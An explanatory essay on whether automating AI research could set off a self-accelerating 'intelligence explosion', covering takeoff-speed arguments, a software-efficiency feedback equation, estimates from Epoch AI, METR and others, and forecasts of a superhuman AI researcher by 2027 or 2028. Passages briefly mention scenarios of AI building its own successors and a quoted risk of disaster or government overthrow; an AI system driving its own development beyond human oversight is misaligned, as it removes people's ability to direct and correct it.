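Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that change would be fast but continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build AI that is slightly worse at it, and companies will use that, so research will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky's side replied that small differences between chimpanzee and human brains had enormous consequences. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies are trying hard to make AI useful at every stage.

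Christiano also proposed a test that counts the change as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and as sudden if it does not. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. If growth in successive years is 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 100%, output more than doubles in the first four years, so the change counts as gradual. If growth is 3%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 100%, output rises by only 25% in the first four years, so the change counts as sudden.

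The test is clear, but it measures the economy rather than AI. If a company's models became vastly more capable in six months but the rest of the world took ten years to adopt them, the test would record a gradual change.

### The feedback equation

Economists describe the feedback with an equation for the growth of software efficiency:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when a given level of AI ability needs half as much computing power. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits could delay an explosion even after AI has automated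 research. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

When people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then doubles whenever A does, so each doubling of A multiplies A's growth rate by 2^(λ − β).

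The table shows how long each doubling takes in two invented cases, if the first takes a year.

| Doubling of software efficiency | λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 16 months |
| Third | 7 months | 21 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 28 months |
| Fifth | 4 months | 36 months |
| Sixth | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total | 3.3 years | 13.4 years |

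When λ is greater than β, every doubling comes sooner than the last. In the first case, software becomes infinitely efficient under the formula after about 50 months. Real software has limits, so the exponents would have to change before then. When λ is less than β, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research. Full automation alone therefore doesn't guarantee Good's explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

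Full automation could still bring a burst of progress in both cases, if AI supplies far more research effort than people did. The exponents determine whether progress then keeps accelerating or slows down. Even in the explosive case, progress could come in small steps, but the public would see larger and larger jumps from a company that released a model every six months.

### Partial automation and a fixed supply of chips

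The explosive case assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. Effort rises by less if people still do part of the work or if AI researchers have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments.

Suppose doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only 2^m. Progress then speeds up on its own only if m × λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, m has to be above 0.5. If AI's contribution has a 30% weight in total research effort, doubling that contribution raises total effort by 23%. In that case m is 0.3, which is too low for progress to speed up on its own.

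| Situation | m | Change in growth rate with each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AI carries 30% of the weight in research, and people the rest | 0.3 | −10% |
| AI carries 60% of the weight, and people the rest | 0.6 | +6% |
| AI does all the thinking, but experiments on a fixed number of chips carry 60% of the weight | 0.4 | −5% |
| AI does everything, and nothing else holds it back | 1 | +32% |

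In this example, the feedback becomes self-sustaining once AI accounts for half of the weight in research, well before full automation. The automated share could rise steadily even as progress went from slowing down to speeding up. But a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an explosion even if AI did all the thinking.

These weights don't stay fixed if thinking and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. Experiments then limit research more as AI makes thinking abundant. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates how well one can replace the other from the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. At that value, a software-driven explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. With the same value in the formula from Jones's model of bottlenecks, unlimited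 thinking would increase research effort only fivefold if thinking and experiments began with equal weight.

But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies can support either a high or a low value. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. That helps a lot if small experiments are enough, but much less if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones.

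Chips can limit progress in training too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better software makes AI more capable only as long as training runs are large enough to benefit from it. In that case, if companies stopped enlarging their training runs, AI researchers could keep discovering better methods without producing more capable models.

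More capable AI also earns companies money they can spend on chips, which would loosen these limits. This works more slowly than improving software, because companies have to build the data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Estimates of the feedback's strength

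In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate λ ÷ β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else slows progress, a ratio above 1 produces an explosion. From past progress in areas such as image recognition, they concluded that the ratio could well be above 1.

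In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then asked how large the explosion might be. They used a central value of 1.2 for the ratio and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

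Epoch AI estimated returns to software research in several areas and found that a software-driven explosion was about as likely as not if research depended only on thinking. But it thinks such an explosion is unlikely because that assumption is probably wrong. It notes that, of the areas it studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but doesn't show that they are essential.

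Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback with partly automated research. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", because people use it for very different things. In a note about the work, METR (2026) explains that for some it means any help AI gives to AI development, and for others full autonomy or growth that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if companies add no staff or chips. Their condition is

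return to research × effort gained per unit of AI ability × ability gained per unit of software efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With these values, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%.

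To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI made little difference to researchers' productivity in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little under 60% of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for such an acceleration, but appears to be getting stronger.

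This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled, because AI can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. If the feedback is too weak, progress would slow again once the company stopped adding staff and chips.

The fourfold figure comes from a survey, and even Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only what people produce, and research depends on computing power too. Salaries have been around a third of the cost of training models. If staff have a weight of one third in research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 1.6. That is about 3% per ECI point, a fifth of what is needed for the feedback.

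This may explain why Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September 2026, when he argued that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions imply the same shortfall if AI had multiplied total research effort by 1.3 to 1.6.

A higher estimate of software progress makes an explosion look closer. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, not threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1, and a fourfold gain in research effort would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But the tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the ECI. Combined with training runs that grow four- to fivefold a year, it would imply gains of about 25 ECI points a year, while the best public score has risen by only 14 to 16 points a year.

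A more serious problem is that the 9% is an average. AI probably helped research much less at the beginning of those 16 points than at the end. If it had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after all 16, each of the last 8 would have added about 13%, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility, which means their estimate can't show that the feedback will remain too weak in 2027.

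### A burst that fades

Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which would cause temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose training requires two processes that each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process almost free, training becomes about twice as efficient, and then the gains stop until AI can improve the other process. The gains can also have natural limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

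Anthropic has measured rapid progress on a narrow task. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real models can be trained 52 times as fast.

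An acceleration might also be confined to abilities that are easy to test. AI could quickly get better at writing efficient code and proving theorems while remaining poor at research that takes months to evaluate. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. But AI that is good only at improving test scores might discover a much better way for models to learn, which would help with everything else.

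METR reports that none of the evidence for these limits is overwhelming, and that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why experts disagree about the same evidence

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four pictures of automated research that the participants had in mind:

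- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and the resulting progress removes each bottleneck in turn.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but improvements become harder to find and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI never learns certain tasks, and they limit the pace of everything else.
- **Expanding pie:** AI takes over existing tasks, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of work from people.

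If the pie of research tasks keeps expanding, much as jobs gain new tasks in Autor's account, research could become very fast and still always need people.

The same evidence can support opposite conclusions. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only needed better software tools and would then catch up quickly. Similarly, AI's success at coding might lead to automation of the remaining tasks, or it might just show that coding is unusually easy to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

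This seems a little too pessimistic now. Much more data has appeared since the workshop, and we can see from OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for individual tasks whether AI is progressing on the hard ones. But evidence about judgement, the ability most in dispute, is still limited. Anthropic repeated its test of Claude's suggested next steps at 127 moments where the researcher had made a good choice. Claude's suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time, compared with 64% where the researcher had taken a wrong turn.

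Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it considers the least likely, progress stalls because larger models stop bringing gains or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which it thinks is probably beginning, AI does most of the development work while people choose directions and judge results. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and only computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods limit the pace. Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good judgement, since most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in its technology's prospects, and it acknowledges that checking Claude's code has already become a bottleneck.

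### Whether AI could automate researchers before everyone else

Epoch AI makes a different argument against a sudden change that starts inside AI companies. It argues that AI able to replace researchers completely could also do most other jobs, so society would see large waves of automation long before AI took over research.

To support this, Epoch AI judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks O*NET lists for medical scientists require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, such as writing or mathematics. Only one of the five most important tasks was in that group. The others involve handling samples, using equipment, coordinating with people or managing long projects. A rougher analysis of 12 research occupations, in which GPT-4.5 classified the tasks, gave a similar result.

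The argument is convincing for medicine but weaker for AI research, where nearly all the work happens on a computer. An AI researcher has to manage long projects and work with other people but doesn't have to handle tissue samples. AI companies also have more data about their own work than about anyone else's. So far, automation seems to have gone further inside these companies than in most other firms. That doesn't refute Epoch AI's argument, which is about replacing researchers completely, because no company has done so.

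If AI did take over AI research first, it might still be unable to do other jobs. According to Toner and colleagues, its abilities would spread quickly only if it could learn new tasks from little data and manage without long series of real-world experiments. Otherwise, everything else would be automated later than AI companies, and the delay might give governments time to respond.

### Forecasts before and after METR's audit

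Davidson's 2023 forecast of about three years between the 20% and 100% marks came from a model with the same feedback between software and research. According to *the ai explosion might never happen*, the forecast's 80% interval ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years, which covers both a very sudden change and a fairly slow one.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two later forecasts. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors reported that, according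 to some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, changed its view the most. The scenario looked too fast in early 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

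The group's forecasts nevertheless moved earlier during the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has such a system when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

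On 10 November, five days after METR published its audit, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030.

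They used several methods, with these results:

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
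| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software-driven explosion | 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only histories in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If METR overestimated how much AI contributed to the acceleration, that one error would make several of the dates too early. The trend in automation levels is also a weak basis for a forecast, as the earlier calculations with the 26% figure showed.

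The February 2027 date deserves particular caution because it comes from a model that had just failed to predict how much AI was already speeding up progress. In August, even the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to change their minds after that, but they acknowledge that they could not reach strong conclusions about what was wrong with the model. When they also required the speedup to have been a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

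Others who follow this debate were alarmed too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. This fits his earlier argument, because continuous change can still be extremely fast. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Mother Jones adds that these forecasters belong to a small community, most of whose members expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months.

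Tadepalli, who had largely agreed with METR's findings, thinks others reacted too strongly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the audit is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is better than experts at everything. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt that next step, because it may require data from other fields that AI companies don't have. He also thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, the feedback between AI and research is weaker than it looks, and progress depends more on the supply of chips.

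His first objection is stronger against the forecast of AI that can do all white-collar work than against that of a superhuman AI researcher. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* takes a position between the two and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

### What each side expects by the end of 2028

Some developments would not help settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. AI will probably write even more of the code, its benchmark scores will rise, and research may well go faster for a while. The two sides differ more clearly on the points below, some of which follow from their arguments but are not forecasts they have published.

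| What to watch | If AI progress can sustain its own acceleration | If bottlenecks prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff at leading companies | A company could do without them in 2027 or 2028 | People still choose directions and judge results |
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI scores | Well above the recent 29 points a year, and still rising | Levels off or falls once the easier improvements run out |
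| Progress if companies add chips more slowly | Keeps speeding up | Slows as well |
| Productivity gained per ECI point | Stays above about 15% of total research effort | Stays below that, or exceeds it only briefly |
| Real tasks that AI completes reliably | Some that take people months or years | Mostly tasks of hours or days |

The most informative evidence would be how fast AI progresses when the supply of chips slows, because that would separate the effect of AI's own work from the effect of more computing power. It is also the hardest evidence to get while companies keep building data centres. A company could test this on a small scale by giving some teams more AI systems to do research, but no more chips for experiments, and comparing their results with those of other teams.

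Evidence about real tasks may come sooner. Naam points out that, according to influential forecasts, by 2027 AI should be able to do tasks that take people years. Anthropic's projection is more modest. If the trend continues, AI will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still could not complete most of the company's own four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Naam would expect the gap between such results and the forecasts to be even wider in a year.

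Epoch AI predicts that AI will replace many workers in ordinary occupations, visibly enough to change public opinion, before any company can do without its researchers. The order in which jobs change would test this prediction. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive within about a year, which leaves little time for so many other workers to be replaced first. Under Tadepalli's argument, AI research could be automated first, and other white-collar work would follow only after AI companies had gathered data about it.
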